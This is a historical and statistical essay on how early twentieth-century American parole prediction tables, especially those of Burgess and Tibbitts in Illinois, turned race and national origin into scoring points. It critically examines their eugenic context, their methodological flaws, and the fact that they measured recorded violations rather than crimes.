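# Race and national origin as inputs to early parole prediction instruments

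## Parole and the first prediction tables

Parole prediction instruments are scoring tables that parole boards can use to estimate how likely a prisoner is to break the terms of an early release. American sociologists built the first of them in the 1920s and 1930s. They compared the files of former prisoners who had kept parole with the files of those who had broken it, looking for recorded facts on which the two groups differed. The result was an actuarial instrument, a fixed rule based on the outcomes of past cases that turns the facts in a file into a score. These facts ranged from a man's work record and earlier convictions to the neighbourhood he came from. Several tables also included race or nationality, so a man whose group had a poor record on parole got a worse score for belonging to it, whatever he had done himself.

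### The indeterminate sentence

Parole boards had a use for forecasts because American courts gave indeterminate sentences, which are prison terms with a minimum and a maximum whose actual length a parole board decides. Someone with a term of one to ten years might leave after two, live outside under supervision, and go back to prison if the authorities recorded a violation. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) describes how powers were divided by 1970, when every state and the federal government had such a system. Legislatures set the maximum, and judges had wide discretion over whether to impose prison or probation. Prisoners became eligible for parole after about a third of the maximum, and the board chose the date of release.

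*Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces parole to the Australian penal colony of the early nineteenth century, where administrators got better work out of English convicts if good conduct could earn them earlier release. American reformers later combined this practice with the idea that prison should remake character. Their "reformatories" offered schooling and job training during sentences that often ran to ten or twenty years. Zebulon Brockway, who ran the best known of them at Elmira, New York, boasted that his methods would reform 80 per cent of inmates, and he attributed the failures to inborn defect. The long sentences let the parole board release early anyone it thought reformed and hold anyone it thought beyond reform for the full maximum, which could mean decades for a minor crime.

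Harcourt cites a statement by Roscoe Pound, John Henry Wigmore and other law professors, associated with a national conference in Chicago in 1909, which called for "the individualization of penal treatment", meaning that the punishment should fit the man and the causes of his crime. A parole board that followed this principle had to judge a prisoner's future, and the details of his offence were of limited help. In *Selection for Parole*, a 1951 manual for boards published by the Russell Sage Foundation, Lloyd Ohlin held that there was a right moment to release each prisoner, which depended on the law, the effect of prison life and his prospects outside. Of these, his prospects were the hardest to judge.

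### Counting successes and failures

In 1923 Sam Warner, a professor at the University of Oregon, compared men who had succeeded on parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory with men who had failed. He wanted to see whether the sixty-odd pieces of information the board had on each man could help predict the outcome. He concluded that the board was right to ignore nearly all of it, and that a glance at the figures was enough to see this.

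Hornell Hart, then a child welfare researcher in Iowa, replied within the year. He ran statistical tests on Warner's comparisons, which Warner had not done, and found that many of the differences between violators and the rest were larger than chance would readily produce. He proposed that boards add up the informative facts about a prisoner to get a "prognostic score". In his imaginary example, Will Smith has 21 points, and 80 per cent of earlier men with scores near 21 had broken parole. Hart's short paper set out the idea of the parole table in full, but he never built one. His claim that the Massachusetts board could have halved its violations by using data it already collected was therefore a projection.

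In a prediction table, a *factor* is a recorded characteristic, such as work record or nationality, and each of its categories is a *subclass*. The *violation rate* of a group is the share of its parolees whom officials recorded as having broken parole. The *base rate* is the violation rate of a whole population or group, regardless of its members' other characteristics. A subclass is more useful for prediction the further its violation rate is from the base rate. If 30 per cent of all parolees and 30 per cent of former farmhands violate parole, knowing that a man was a farmhand does not help predict whether he will. An *experience table* lists the past violation rate at each score, which a parole board uses as the expected rate for the next man with that score.

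Witmer (1927) made similar comparisons in Wisconsin in *Some Factors in Success or Failure on Parole*, as did Howard Borden, a prison statistician, in a prediction study published in New Jersey in 1928. Stevenson and Cox found no sign that anyone used Borden's study, but a scandal in Illinois led a prison system to adopt a prediction table.

### The Illinois commission

Crime had been rising in Illinois, and many residents believed that parole was for sale. In 1926 inmates armed with scissors murdered a deputy warden during an escape. Police searched his office and found letters that, according to Stevenson and Cox, revealed that he and other prominent officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. Calls to abolish parole grew louder, and the governor appointed a commission of outside experts to study the system.

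The commission's report came out in 1928 as *The workings of the indeterminate-sentence law and the parole system in Illinois*. Andrew Bruce, Albert Harno, Ernest Burgess and John Landesco addressed it to Hinton Clabaugh, the chairman of the state's Parole Board. Burgess wrote the part on what made men succeed or fail on parole. He was a University of Chicago sociologist known for his work on cities, not a statistician, though he sat in on a colleague's statistics course in 1927. It was the only original study of parole prediction he published.

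Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, a third from each of three Illinois prisons, and sorted them on 21 factors, nationality among them. A man earned one point for each factor on which he fell in a subclass with a violation rate below the overall one. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, a short history by a sociologist who had once worked at the Illinois prison in Joliet, reprints the experience table that came out of this. Its rates imply the numbers of violators shown beside them:

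| Points | Men | Violators | Violated parole (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1 |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1 |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9 |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1 |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0 |

The table covers 1,000 men, and its rates, weighted by the size of each row, give an overall violation rate of about 28.5 per cent. It let a board distinguish a man with a 1.5 per cent risk from one with a 76 per cent risk, instead of assigning every man the overall rate. The steady rise from row to row impressed readers. But the extreme rates rest on small groups (the 76 per cent comes from 19 violators among 25 men), and more than a quarter of the sample scored from 7 to 9 points, where the odds of violation were closer to even. Within a few years, Illinois was using a version of the instrument in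 several prisons.

Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, a husband and wife at Harvard, were doing nearly the same work in Massachusetts at the same time as Burgess. They followed up some 500 men from the state reformatory and reported finding 95 per cent of them. Their 1930 book, *500 Criminal Careers*, caused an uproar with its claim that about 80 per cent had failed, although the Gluecks counted as failure some conduct that was neither a parole violation nor a crime. Their main instrument used six facts: three on the offence and criminal record, two on work habits and one on mental abnormality. They weighted each by how well it separated successes from failures, whereas Burgess had given every factor the same weight.

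The Gluecks also left out race and nationality. This seems odd, since only 30 per cent of their men were native-born children of native-born parents, which left plenty of variety in national origin to tabulate. Stevenson and Cox consider two explanations. One is that Massachusetts was overwhelmingly white, but so was Illinois, where Burgess included the factor anyway. The other is that the Gluecks, who were Jewish and the children of eastern European immigrants, may have been warier of ethnic categories. Both explanations are guesses. Schuessler does not mention the omission, but thought the Gluecks' first tables very similar to Burgess's in form and significance, so the method evidently did not need race to work.

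### Race in life insurance

Schuessler likened the parole actuary to a life insurance statistician, who tabulates past deaths by age and projects the rates forward. Insurers had already faced a dispute over race forty years before Burgess. According to Ochigame's *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which draws on the historian Dan Bouk, American life insurance corporations began to charge different rates by race in 1881. Prudential and Metropolitan penalised Black policyholders, while cooperative insurers charged all their members the same. The corporations defended their rates by arguing that average mortality differed between the races.

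In 1884 Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts who came from South Carolina, proposed a bill to forbid the practice. Its opponents cited death statistics. Chappelle and his allies argued that a forecast based on the past did not account for Black Americans' potential for equality. Their case did not rest on disputing the averages. The bill passed, and Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and New Jersey passed similar ones.

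The insurers' practice is a clear early case of what economists now call statistical discrimination, treating a person according to a group's average because the average is informative. Neither Ochigame nor Schuessler shows that Burgess borrowed the racial part of it from insurers, and the two practices may be similar only in method. But anyone who put nationality into a parole table in 1928 was doing something that legislators in several northern states had already considered and prohibited in insurance.

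### Eugenic criminology and the Chicago School

Eugenics sought to improve a population by controlling who had children. *Eugenic criminology*, a term that Stevenson and Cox take from the historian Nicole Rafter, is the related belief that crime comes mostly from inherited defects of body or mind. Cesare Lombroso, an Italian physician, argued in the late nineteenth century that many criminals were throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution, recognisable by their jaws and ears. His American followers instead attributed crime to defects of the mind, using labels such as "feeblemindedness" and psychopathy, and proposed lifelong confinement for people with these defects, partly to prevent them from having children. Hastings Hart of the Russell Sage Foundation, the father of Hornell Hart, proposed this in 1913.

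These writers also ranked races and nationalities. Lombroso blamed American homicide on "the primitive instincts of the savage" in Black Americans. Charles Davenport, the leading American eugenicist, warned in 1911 that immigration from south-eastern Europe would make the population more criminal. Some of the statistical tools of the day also came from eugenics, since Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed regression and much of modern statistics while studying heredity for eugenic ends.

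By the 1920s few scholars still thought that crime came solely from born criminals, and Burgess's department at Chicago was becoming known for a different account. In his model of the city, crime is concentrated in a "transitional zone" of poverty, rapid turnover of residents and friction between ethnic groups. If that is right, the high arrest rate of a newly arrived group has much to do with where its members can afford to live, and the rate should fall as families move out.

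Stevenson and Cox argue that the parole tables nevertheless grew out of eugenic criminology. They concede that the early authors seldom said so, and base their argument on the tables' purpose, their vocabulary and the beliefs of the people who built them. The tables were meant to separate prisoners a board could release from those it should hold as long as the law allowed, which is what Hastings Hart and the Italians had wanted from the indeterminate sentence. The vocabulary included "mental age", personality types, and criminal types such as the occasional and the habitual offender. Almost all of Burgess's 21 factors described the man at about the time of sentencing. Only his punishment record in prison could count as a measure of reform, so Stevenson and Cox interpret the score as a ranking of fixed criminal propensity.

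The point about purpose is the strongest of these. The point about timing is weaker because the timing has a more ordinary explanation. Schuessler reports that critics complained early on that the pioneers used whatever information was on hand, and prison files contained mostly what officials wrote down when a man arrived. Stevenson and Cox also cite as evidence Burgess's opening page, which contrasts a hardened, vicious convict with a widow's son led astray, but Burgess presents these as the public's images of prisoners and says that most prisoners fall somewhere between them.

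Historians have more often read the Chicago School as an opponent of eugenics. Morgan Shahan, in a 2020 dissertation on parole in Chicago, writes that Burgess and his student Ferris Laune, the first actuary in the Illinois prisons, believed that society made the criminal. Khalil Gibran Muhammad, in *The Condemnation of Blackness*, credits the school with refuting the eugenicists' picture of the pathological immigrant. But he also argues, more importantly for the tables, that the same generation of social scientists used crime statistics to show that the Irish, Italians and Jews could assimilate "by explicit contrast to the Negro". A sociologist could therefore reject a biological explanation of immigrant crime and still treat the crime figures of Black Americans as evidence about Black Americans.

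Eugenic belief and racial scoring did not always go together. The Gluecks were the most openly eugenic of the early predictors. They wanted expert tribunals with power to hold dangerous people for life, and they recommended sterilisation for some delinquent women. Yet their instrument did not include race, while the Chicago sociologist who wrote about neighbourhoods scored nationality.

### What the documents show about Burgess

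Stevenson and Cox describe Burgess as a member of the American Eugenics Society and a board member of its journal, *Eugenics Quarterly*. The dated membership list they cite for him is from 1956, twenty-eight years after the parole report. For Laune and Borden, they cite lists from 1930. Burgess's membership therefore strongly suggests a lasting sympathy with eugenics, but it is poor evidence of what he had in mind when he drew up the table.

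The 1924 edition of the textbook Burgess wrote with his colleague Robert Park is closer in time. Park and Burgess called Davenport "a foremost American student of heredity" and reprinted a passage in which he advised segregating the "feeble-minded", paupers and "criminalistic" during their reproductive years. They presented it as an indication of how precisely science could predict the inheritance of innate traits. The book also reprints Park's view that each race has its own temperament, and that Black people are by nature neither intellectual nor idealist but "the lady among the races". Nothing shows that Burgess would have put it that way. The two men also wrote that the older habit of blaming crime on either biological defect or economic inequality was under sharp challenge, and that crime belonged in a larger setting of social interaction.

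Burgess's 1923 article on the delinquent as a person is ambiguous in the same way. He rejected Lombroso's simple scheme and left inborn traits to psychiatry and psychology, while sociology would study the person as shaped by others. Yet one of his cases was a Black youth who, in Burgess's account, became a gang leader to compensate for "physical and mental inferiority". Later, when a Black student wrote a master's thesis under him on delinquency in Black Chicago, Burgess asked whether "biological difference" had contributed to it. A supervisor might ask any student that question to test the argument, but the article makes it look more like a possibility Burgess took seriously.

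The record supports a narrower claim than that Burgess's table descended from eugenics. Burgess thought heredity mattered but did not consider it his subject, and he associated with people who took racial differences in character for granted. He could build his table without settling these questions, because he only had to determine whether each nationality's violation rate was above or below the average.

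## How race and national origin were turned into points

Burgess treated nationality as he treated every other factor. At each prison he took consecutive cases, working backwards from 31 December 1924, so every man had been out at least two and a half years by the time of the study. He worked out each subclass's violation rate separately for each prison and compared it with that prison's average, which was 28.4 per cent at Joliet, 26.5 per cent at Menard and 22.1 per cent at Pontiac. A man got a point if his subclass's rate was below the average for his prison. This way of scoring became known as the Burgess method.

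Harcourt lists 22 factors, of which Burgess scored 21. Six concerned the case: the type of offence, the number of accomplices, the plea, the sentence, the time served, and whether the judge and prosecutor had recommended leniency. Four concerned the man's criminal record, his work record, his punishments in prison, and whether he was a first, occasional, habitual or professional offender. Eight described his background: his father's nationality, his parents' household, his marital status, his "social type", his county, the size of his community, the type of neighbourhood, and whether he lived where police arrested him or was passing through. The last four were his age, his mental age, and a psychiatrist's opinions of his personality and prospects.

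### From a violation rate to a point

Burgess assigned points by whether a group's violation rate was above or below the average, regardless of how far it was from the average. The work record factor is an example. Vold's *Prediction Methods and Parole* (1931), a study of Minnesota parolees, reprints Burgess's rates for Joliet. Men with no previous work record had a violation rate of 44.4 per cent, casual workers 30.3 per cent, irregular workers 24.3 per cent and regular workers 12.2 per cent. Burgess gave a point to both regular and irregular workers, although the irregular workers had violated parole about twice as often. He gave none to casual workers, whose rate was only six percentage points higher than that of irregular workers.

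Burgess's method also guaranteed that every factor would affect the scores. The overall violation rate is an average of the subclass rates, weighted by the number of men in each. Unless all the subclasses have exactly the same rate, at least one must be below the average and at least one above it. So every factor gave points to some men and not to others, however small the differences in violation rates. Burgess set no minimum difference for awarding points, whether for nationality or any other factor.

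### Father's nationality

Burgess scored the nationality of the prisoner's father, so a man born in Chicago could gain or lose a point for his father's country of origin. Harcourt quotes Burgess's finding that violation rates were lowest among "more recent immigrants like the Italian, Polish and Lithuanian" and highest among "the older immigrants like the Irish, British and German", but Harcourt does not give the rates. If this pattern held at a given prison, an Italian's son got the point there and an Irishman's son did not.

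Italians were among the men with the best records on parole, contrary to Davenport's warning about south-eastern Europeans. Burgess scored them favourably because he derived his points from the counts. A table based on a eugenic ranking of nationalities would have penalised them, so his scoring is evidence against tracing this particular factor to eugenics.

Black prisoners were the second-largest group under the nationality factor, with 152 men at Pontiac, 216 at Menard and 201 at Joliet, or 569 (19 per cent) of the 3,000. According to Harcourt, Burgess gave these counts but reported no other findings by race. Burgess must have had a violation rate for Black parolees at each prison, since he could not otherwise have scored them on the factor, but Harcourt does not say whether they received the point. Later tables penalised Black prisoners, but that is not enough to show that Burgess's did.

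National origin also came in under "social type", a factor whose subclasses included hobo, ne'er-do-well, drunkard, gangster, farm boy and "recent immigrant". Harcourt reprints the rates for each prison:

| Subclass | Joliet (%) | Menard (%) | Pontiac (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrant | 4.0 | 16.7 | 36.8 |
| Drug addict | 83.3 | 66.7 | 4.3 |
| Gangster | 24.1 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Farm boy | 16.7 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
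| All men | 28.4 | 26.5 | 22.1 |

Recent immigrants earned a point at Joliet and Menard but not at Pontiac, a reformatory for younger offenders. Their violation rate was one-seventh of the average at Joliet and well above the average at Pontiac. Burgess's Pontiac sample may have contained a different kind of immigrant, or so few immigrants that a handful of cases determined the rate. Either way, the point did not measure a fixed trait of immigrants. The figures for drug addicts are even more erratic, and under the rule as Vold describes it, being an addict earned a point at Pontiac.

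Vold objected that such subclasses were subjective and overlapped. The same man could be a hobo, a drunkard and a gangster, so his classification was largely a matter of chance, and Vold doubted that anyone else could sort 1,000 cases as Burgess had. Factors could overlap too. A recent Italian immigrant could gain one point for his father's nationality and another for his social type, although both described much the same fact.

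A third racial element is known only from Burgess's private notes. Stevenson and Cox cite Benjamin Wiggins, who found in *Calculating Race* (2020) that the notes divided the neighbourhood factor into nine categories, including "negro neighborhoods" and "negro rooming house neighborhoods". With these categories, neighbourhood was an explicit input for race, meaning one that the scoring rule itself uses. If Burgess scored the men by these categories, a Black prisoner's race could count twice, under nationality and under neighbourhood.

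### What one point was worth

Two hypothetical men leaving Joliet are in the same subclass on 20 of the factors and have ten points each from them. One man's father came from Italy and the other's from Ireland. If the rates at Joliet follow the pattern that Burgess described, the nationality factor gives the Italian's son one more point and the Irishman's son none, for totals of 11 and 10.

In the Joliet table, 22.7 per cent of the men with 11 points had violated parole, and 34.1 per cent of the men with 10. The expected rate for the Irishman's son is therefore about 50 per cent higher, only because of his father's birthplace. The two rates also fall on opposite sides of the prison average of 28.4 per cent, so a board member could call the Irishman's son a worse risk than average and the other man a better one.

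The value of a point depended on where in the table a man stood. These are the changes at each boundary between one row and the next:

| Score without the point | Score with it | Expected violation rate (%) | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 2.2 to 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 13 | 14 | 8.8 to 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 12 | 13 | 15.1 to 8.8 | 6.3 |
| 11 | 12 | 22.7 to 15.1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 11 | 34.1 to 22.7 | 11.4 |
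| 9 | 10 | 43.9 to 34.1 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 7 | 67.1 to 43.9 | 23.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 76.0 to 67.1 | 8.9 |

The point changed nothing between other scores, such as 7 and 8, because Burgess put both in one row. The largest change, from 6 to 7, is partly a result of the same grouping. It separates the 85 men with five or six points from the 287 men with seven to nine, and separate rates for 7, 8 and 9 would probably have shown a more gradual change. The change could be larger for the recently arrived Italian who got two points for his origin. If those points raised his score from 10 to 12, his expected rate fell from 34.1 to 15.1 per cent.

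The rate for 10 points comes from 30 violators among 88 men, and the rate for 11 points from 25 among 110. With groups this small, the difference of 11.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12.6 either way, so these two rows alone are not enough to show that an eleventh point mattered. The steady progression down the whole table makes it likely that it did, but the true difference may not be 11.4 percentage points.

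A more basic problem is that the difference of 11.4 percentage points is between all men with 10 points and all men with 11, whatever factors those points came from, so it does not measure nationality. Suppose that Irishmen's sons had violated parole slightly more often than average and Italians' sons slightly less, with a gap of two percentage points. Burgess's rule would have turned this gap into one point, and the experience table would then have turned that point into a difference of 11.4 percentage points between two individuals. The rule could also shrink a large difference between groups, since a group with a violation rate far below average still got only one point.

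### White marks and black marks

Clark Tibbitts, who had been the research assistant on Burgess's study, used the records of 3,000 youths from the Pontiac reformatory in a follow-up, *Success or Failure on Parole Can be Predicted* (1931). According to a New York University law dissertation, *Parole; Principles and Practice of a Prison Release Procedure* (1941), 2,000 of the boys had a parole period of one year and 1,000 had a longer one. For the 1,000 with longer parole periods, Tibbitts counted only violations in the first year.

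Tibbitts took 18 factors from Burgess and added four: the type of neighbourhood the boy would return to, his first job on parole, his last work assignment in the institution, and his use of alcohol, which Tibbitts dropped because it made little difference. Burgess had counted only favourable subclasses, but Tibbitts gave a "white mark" for a favourable subclass and a "black mark" for an unfavourable one. According to Schuessler, Tibbitts ignored any subclass whose violation rate was within five percentage points of the overall rate.

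Tibbitts gave the subclass "American (White)" a white mark and "American (Colored)" a black one. Stevenson and Cox report that a boy also got a black mark for coming from a "Negro" community or for returning to one. If Tibbitts applied his five-point rule throughout, the recorded violation rates of Black boys at Pontiac, of boys from Black neighbourhoods and of boys who returned to them must each have been more than five points above the average.

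His threshold improved on Burgess's method because trivial differences no longer counted, but it helped less with small groups. If 25 parolees of one nationality had the same true chance of violating parole as everyone else, 28.4 per cent, luck alone would put their recorded rate more than five points from the average about half the time. They would then get a white or a black mark for it. This was less of a worry for Black parolees because they were a larger group, with 152 among Burgess's 1,000 parolees at Pontiac.

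A Black boy who grew up in a Black neighbourhood and went home to his family could collect three black marks, for his race, for the place he came from and for the place he was going to. If the recorded rates differed by neighbourhood mainly because they differed by race, Tibbitts counted the same difference three times. Burgess's Joliet table gives an idea of the possible effect, although Tibbitts used a different scale. On Burgess's scale, losing three points, from 13 to 10, raised a man's expected violation rate from 8.8 per cent to 34.1 per cent.

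Tibbitts left open why groups differed. In 1930 he and William Ogburn, another Chicago sociologist, wrote a confidential memorandum on the origins of Chicago's criminals. They found that Italians, Jews and the Irish made up 80 per cent of the owners and managers of crime syndicates, and that the largest share of the gunmen were of Italian descent. They added that this might not mean Italians inherited a tendency to crime, and that they had studied only the facts of national origin, not the causes.

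In the memorandum, Italians were prominent among Chicago's gunmen, but in Burgess's study they were among the men least likely to violate parole. Both could be true, since most Italians in prison were probably not syndicate gunmen, and a skilled gangster might avoid trouble with his parole officer. So the same group could look dangerous or safe depending on what the researcher chose to count.

### Laune and the prisoners' hunches

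Laune, the Illinois prison actuary, thought that official files left out the most important things about a prisoner and that the men who lived with him were the ones who really knew him. At Joliet he worked on this idea with Nathan Leopold, who was serving a life sentence because he and Richard Loeb had murdered a fourteen-year-old boy. Leopold later said that he had been the first to wonder whether his hunches about other prisoners could predict who would succeed on parole.

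Laune asked several inmates to estimate the parole chances of 150 men they knew. He also had Leopold and Loeb explain the reasons for their hunches, and he turned their answers into a questionnaire. According to the 1941 dissertation, 60 other inmates pledged to answer it truthfully. The resulting "hunch factors" included stupidity and an excessive interest in clothes.

Laune brought race into the assessment of stupidity by proposing to judge each man's intelligence against the average for his race. He wrote that a Black prisoner would lose nothing "unless he were stupid to the extent of being feeble-minded", while he expected a somewhat higher intelligence quotient from a white man from the city. The same low test result might therefore count against a white man from Chicago but not against a Black man.

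This factor explicitly used race, since nobody could score it without knowing the prisoner's race. Unlike Tibbitts's black mark, it worked in the Black prisoner's favour. Its premise was still demeaning, because Laune treated low intelligence as normal for Black people and therefore as no sign that a particular Black man would fail.

Schuessler reports that the inmates' hunches agreed only moderately with Burgess scores, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.54, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The inmates agreed with each other only slightly more closely. Vold reviewed the method and called it far-fetched. By 1950 the outcomes of 110 of the 150 men could be checked. Lloyd Ohlin and Richard Lawrence found that the hunches had done slightly worse than Burgess's method, and that neither did much better than assuming the overall rate for everyone.

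### Vold's list and the question of weights

Vold's Minnesota study had the same purpose as Burgess's and much the same method, but Vold did not record race. He went through the files of all 1,192 men who left the state prison and the reformatory on parole between July 1922 and June 1927. The item closest to race on his list is "State or country where inmate was born". Unlike Burgess's factor, it would count the Minnesota-born son of an Italian as a native of Minnesota.

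Vold's method helps explain why national origin kept turning up in these studies. The typical file ran to 20 to 25 pages and contained a summary sheet, letters from the prisoner and his relatives, doctors' statements and agents' reports. Vold read six or seven files closely, noted every kind of information they contained, and tried out a draft schedule on about fifty more before settling on his categories. He therefore collected what officials and correspondents had happened to write down, without any theory that birthplace affected conduct on parole. Some of the information was the prisoner's own unverified account. Vold also judged for himself whether each man was lazy or ambitious and whether he was honest.

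He then ranked 34 of the 36 facts available before parole by their contingency coefficients, which measure how closely two sets of categories are related. He scored the men by the Burgess method on the top 17 facts and separately on the bottom 17, so birthplace very probably went into one of the two tables. He also split his cases at random into halves to check whether the rates were similar in both.

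Vold was also interested in whether a factor should count in proportion to its importance. Critics had objected almost at once to Burgess's equal weights. The Gluecks instead scored a man by adding up the failure rates of the subclasses he belonged to. Their table for parole boards used the six facts on record before a man entered the reformatory and how often he broke its rules. Possible totals ran from 274 to 499. In the five years after parole, 7.1 per cent of men with totals up to 325 had been complete failures, compared with 82.8 per cent of men with totals of 476 or above.

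Burgess's work record figures show how the two scoring methods differ. His method gave regular and irregular workers one point each and casual workers none. The Gluecks' method would have added 12.2 to a regular worker's failure score, 24.3 to an irregular worker's and 30.3 to a casual worker's, so the large difference between regular and irregular work would have counted for more than the small one between irregular and casual work.

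Weighting would also have changed how much nationality counted. Suppose again that Irishmen's sons had a violation rate two percentage points higher than Italians' sons. In a Glueck score, this would have added 2 to a total that can vary by 225, which would seldom have moved anyone from one row of the table to another. Under the Burgess method, it made a difference of a whole point out of 21. But weighting would not have protected a group with a bad record. If its violation rate was 20 points above that of other groups, the full 20 would have been added to each member's score.

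Weighting also did not correct for overlap between factors. Stevenson and Cox call the Gluecks' approach effectively quite similar to today's regression-based tools, and both do give more weight to stronger predictors. But a regression estimates how much each factor adds when the others are held constant, while the Gluecks took each failure rate separately and added them up. If they had included both race and neighbourhood, they would have counted the overlap between them twice, as Burgess's method did.

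Vold tried both ways of scoring on his own data and concluded that weighting made little difference, because they ranked the men almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92. In 1955 Schuessler thought that later research had weakened this conclusion without overturning it. Bernard Kirby's table for 455 federal parolees was slightly more efficient with statistically chosen weights than with arbitrary ones. Vold's correlation describes the whole group, however, and two men with nearly the same rank under both methods can still fall on different sides of a boundary under one of them. Vold also had no race factor, so he could not test how weighting would affect such a factor.

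Vold was less sure about which factors to include. The Gluecks began with about fifty categories and discarded those with low contingency coefficients, while Burgess kept all of his. Vold thought each method rested on an untested assumption. Burgess assumed that adding many weak predictors together would improve a forecast, and the Gluecks assumed that it would not. Four of the Gluecks' seven factors concerned earlier offences or breaches of prison rules, and Vold worried that this might lean too heavily on the idea of "once a criminal, always a criminal". He wanted both methods tested under controlled conditions.

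The Gluecks may have left out national origin because it had only a weak connection with failure. They had information on where the men's parents were born, since they reported how many of the men were native-born children of native-born parents, and their selection rule discarded dozens of other categories for weak connections. This explanation is a guess, like the two that Stevenson and Cox consider, but it is simpler because it doesn't depend on how the Gluecks felt about scoring people by ancestry.

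### Where the points were used

Illinois is the only state in this period for which there is good evidence that officials used a table that included race or national origin. Laune wrote that the state expected its actuaries to improve on the tables that Burgess and Tibbitts had made, not just apply them. Both tables had a nationality factor, and Tibbitts's explicitly marked Black prisoners down.

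The other instruments and studies had less effect on prisoners. Nothing in the accounts by Schuessler and by Stevenson and Cox suggests that the Illinois board relied on hunch scores. Vold offered his tables as a demonstration. Charlotte Klein, a Chicago student, compared Black and white girls throughout her 1935 thesis on 160 girls paroled from an Illinois training school, but she did not build an instrument or turn her comparisons into points.

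In *History, Race, and Prediction*, a review of Harcourt's book *Against Prediction*, the legal historian Gross (2008) says that most of the early models included race. This is fair if national origin counts as race. But the Gluecks' table contradicts Gross's claim that race "has always been one of the predictive factors for parole violation". Gross agrees with Harcourt that the models were hardly used outside Illinois until the 1970s. Harcourt reports that by 1961 only one other state used statistical prediction in parole decisions. Explicit scoring of race continued after the Chicago tables. The first version of California's Base Expectancy Score had only four factors: race, earlier commitments, type of offence and number of escapes.

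Race could also strongly influence a parole board that had no prediction table. Gross cites a study of Alabama in which nearly twice as many Black as white prisoners were paroled in 1940. White employers had written hundreds of letters asking the board for Black farm hands and servants. Being Black could help a prisoner get parole there, on terms that suited the people who wanted his labour, whereas in Illinois it could lower his score.

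There is no comparable evidence that any formal sentencing instrument of the period scored race. The closest candidate is the Gluecks' set of prediction tables. Stevenson and Cox found proposals to use them in sentencing juveniles, but could not establish whether any court did. The tables for children were based on family life, personality tests and psychiatric traits, not race. The documented scoring of race and national origin is therefore limited to parole. But under an indeterminate sentence the parole board set the actual term, so these scores could still affect how long someone was imprisoned.

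## What the tables predicted: recorded violations, not crimes

Every point for race or national origin came from a violation rate, which counts decisions by officials. The parole authorities usually recorded a violation by issuing a warrant for a man's return to prison. He might have robbed a shop or only broken the rules of his parole by seeing old associates again. A man who robbed several shops without being caught was recorded in the table as a success.

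### Three measures of failure

In *Selection for Parole*, Ohlin, who had worked as an actuary in the Illinois prisons, compared three ways of measuring parole outcomes. The ideal measure would cover a man's whole adjustment to life outside, including his family, job and leisure. Ohlin thought this impractical because it would take many trained investigators, and because parole agents did not agree on what good adjustment was.

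The Gluecks had also measured whether a man committed further crimes, detected or not. They won the confidence of some former parolees, who admitted offences that no official had recorded. In other cases the authorities had known about a minor offence and overlooked it to give the man another chance. Ohlin doubted that even the Gluecks had found every offence, and thought their method too expensive for routine use.

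The third measure was whether the authorities had issued a parole violation warrant. Illinois used it because a clerk could read it from the file without judging anyone's conduct. Ohlin warned that tables built on different measures predict different events. Therefore, the Gluecks' finding that about 80 per cent of their men had failed does not show that Massachusetts prisoners were worse than those in Illinois, where Burgess had found violation rates between 22 and 28 per cent.

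A clerk could count warrants without using any judgement, but parole agents used a good deal of it in deciding when to request them. Agents requested warrants when they had evidence of a new crime or only suspected one. They could also request them for "rebellious behavior, mental deviations, or physical defects" that they thought the prison could deal with better, so a man could in principle be counted as a parole failure because he was ill. Agents also ignored minor infractions by men they expected to settle down. Ohlin concluded that a table based on warrants predicts which men will become official "trouble cases".

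He still thought warrants gave a fair approximation of the amount of crime where supervision was good. Some crimes went undetected, and some men went back to prison without having committed one, so the two errors partly offset each other. This is a reasonable defence of the overall rate but a much weaker defence of a comparison between nationalities, which requires the errors to offset each other to the same extent in every group.

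### Broken rules and new crimes

Ohlin also separated the violators by what they had done. "Major" violators had committed a new crime, while "minor" violators had broken the parole rules seriously or repeatedly. His experience table covers 4,941 men paroled from Joliet-Stateville and Menard between 1940 and 1945. A man's score is the number of factors in his favour minus the number against him:

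| Score | All violators (%) | Committed a new crime (%) | Broke parole rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| 0 | 29 | 13 | 16 |
| −1 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| −2 | 46 | 19 | 27 |
| −3 and −4 | 56 | 22 | 34 |
| −5 and −6 | 75 | 13 | 62 |

In every row, more men went back for breaking rules than for new crimes. The men in the bottom row, who had the worst scores, violated parole more than two and a half times as often as men who scored zero, but both groups had the same rate of new crime, 13 per cent. A board member who looked only at the first column would have thought the worst-scoring group was by far the most dangerous.

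There are at least two explanations for this. Agents may have sent the worst-scoring men back to prison before they had time to commit a crime, in which case the supervision worked and the low figure for new crimes understates the danger these men posed. Ohlin leaned toward this explanation because he thought persistent rule-breaking often went with a drift back to crime. Alternatively, agents may have watched these men more closely and so found more broken rules. The table does not show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what a man would have done if his agent had left him alone.

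Enforcement also changed over time. In the Illinois tables for men paroled in the 1920s and early 1930s, new crimes had outnumbered rule violations in the groups with bad scores. Ohlin attributed the later reversal to authorities becoming more concerned about broken rules, and suggested using the relation between the two rates as an index of how closely agents supervised parolees.

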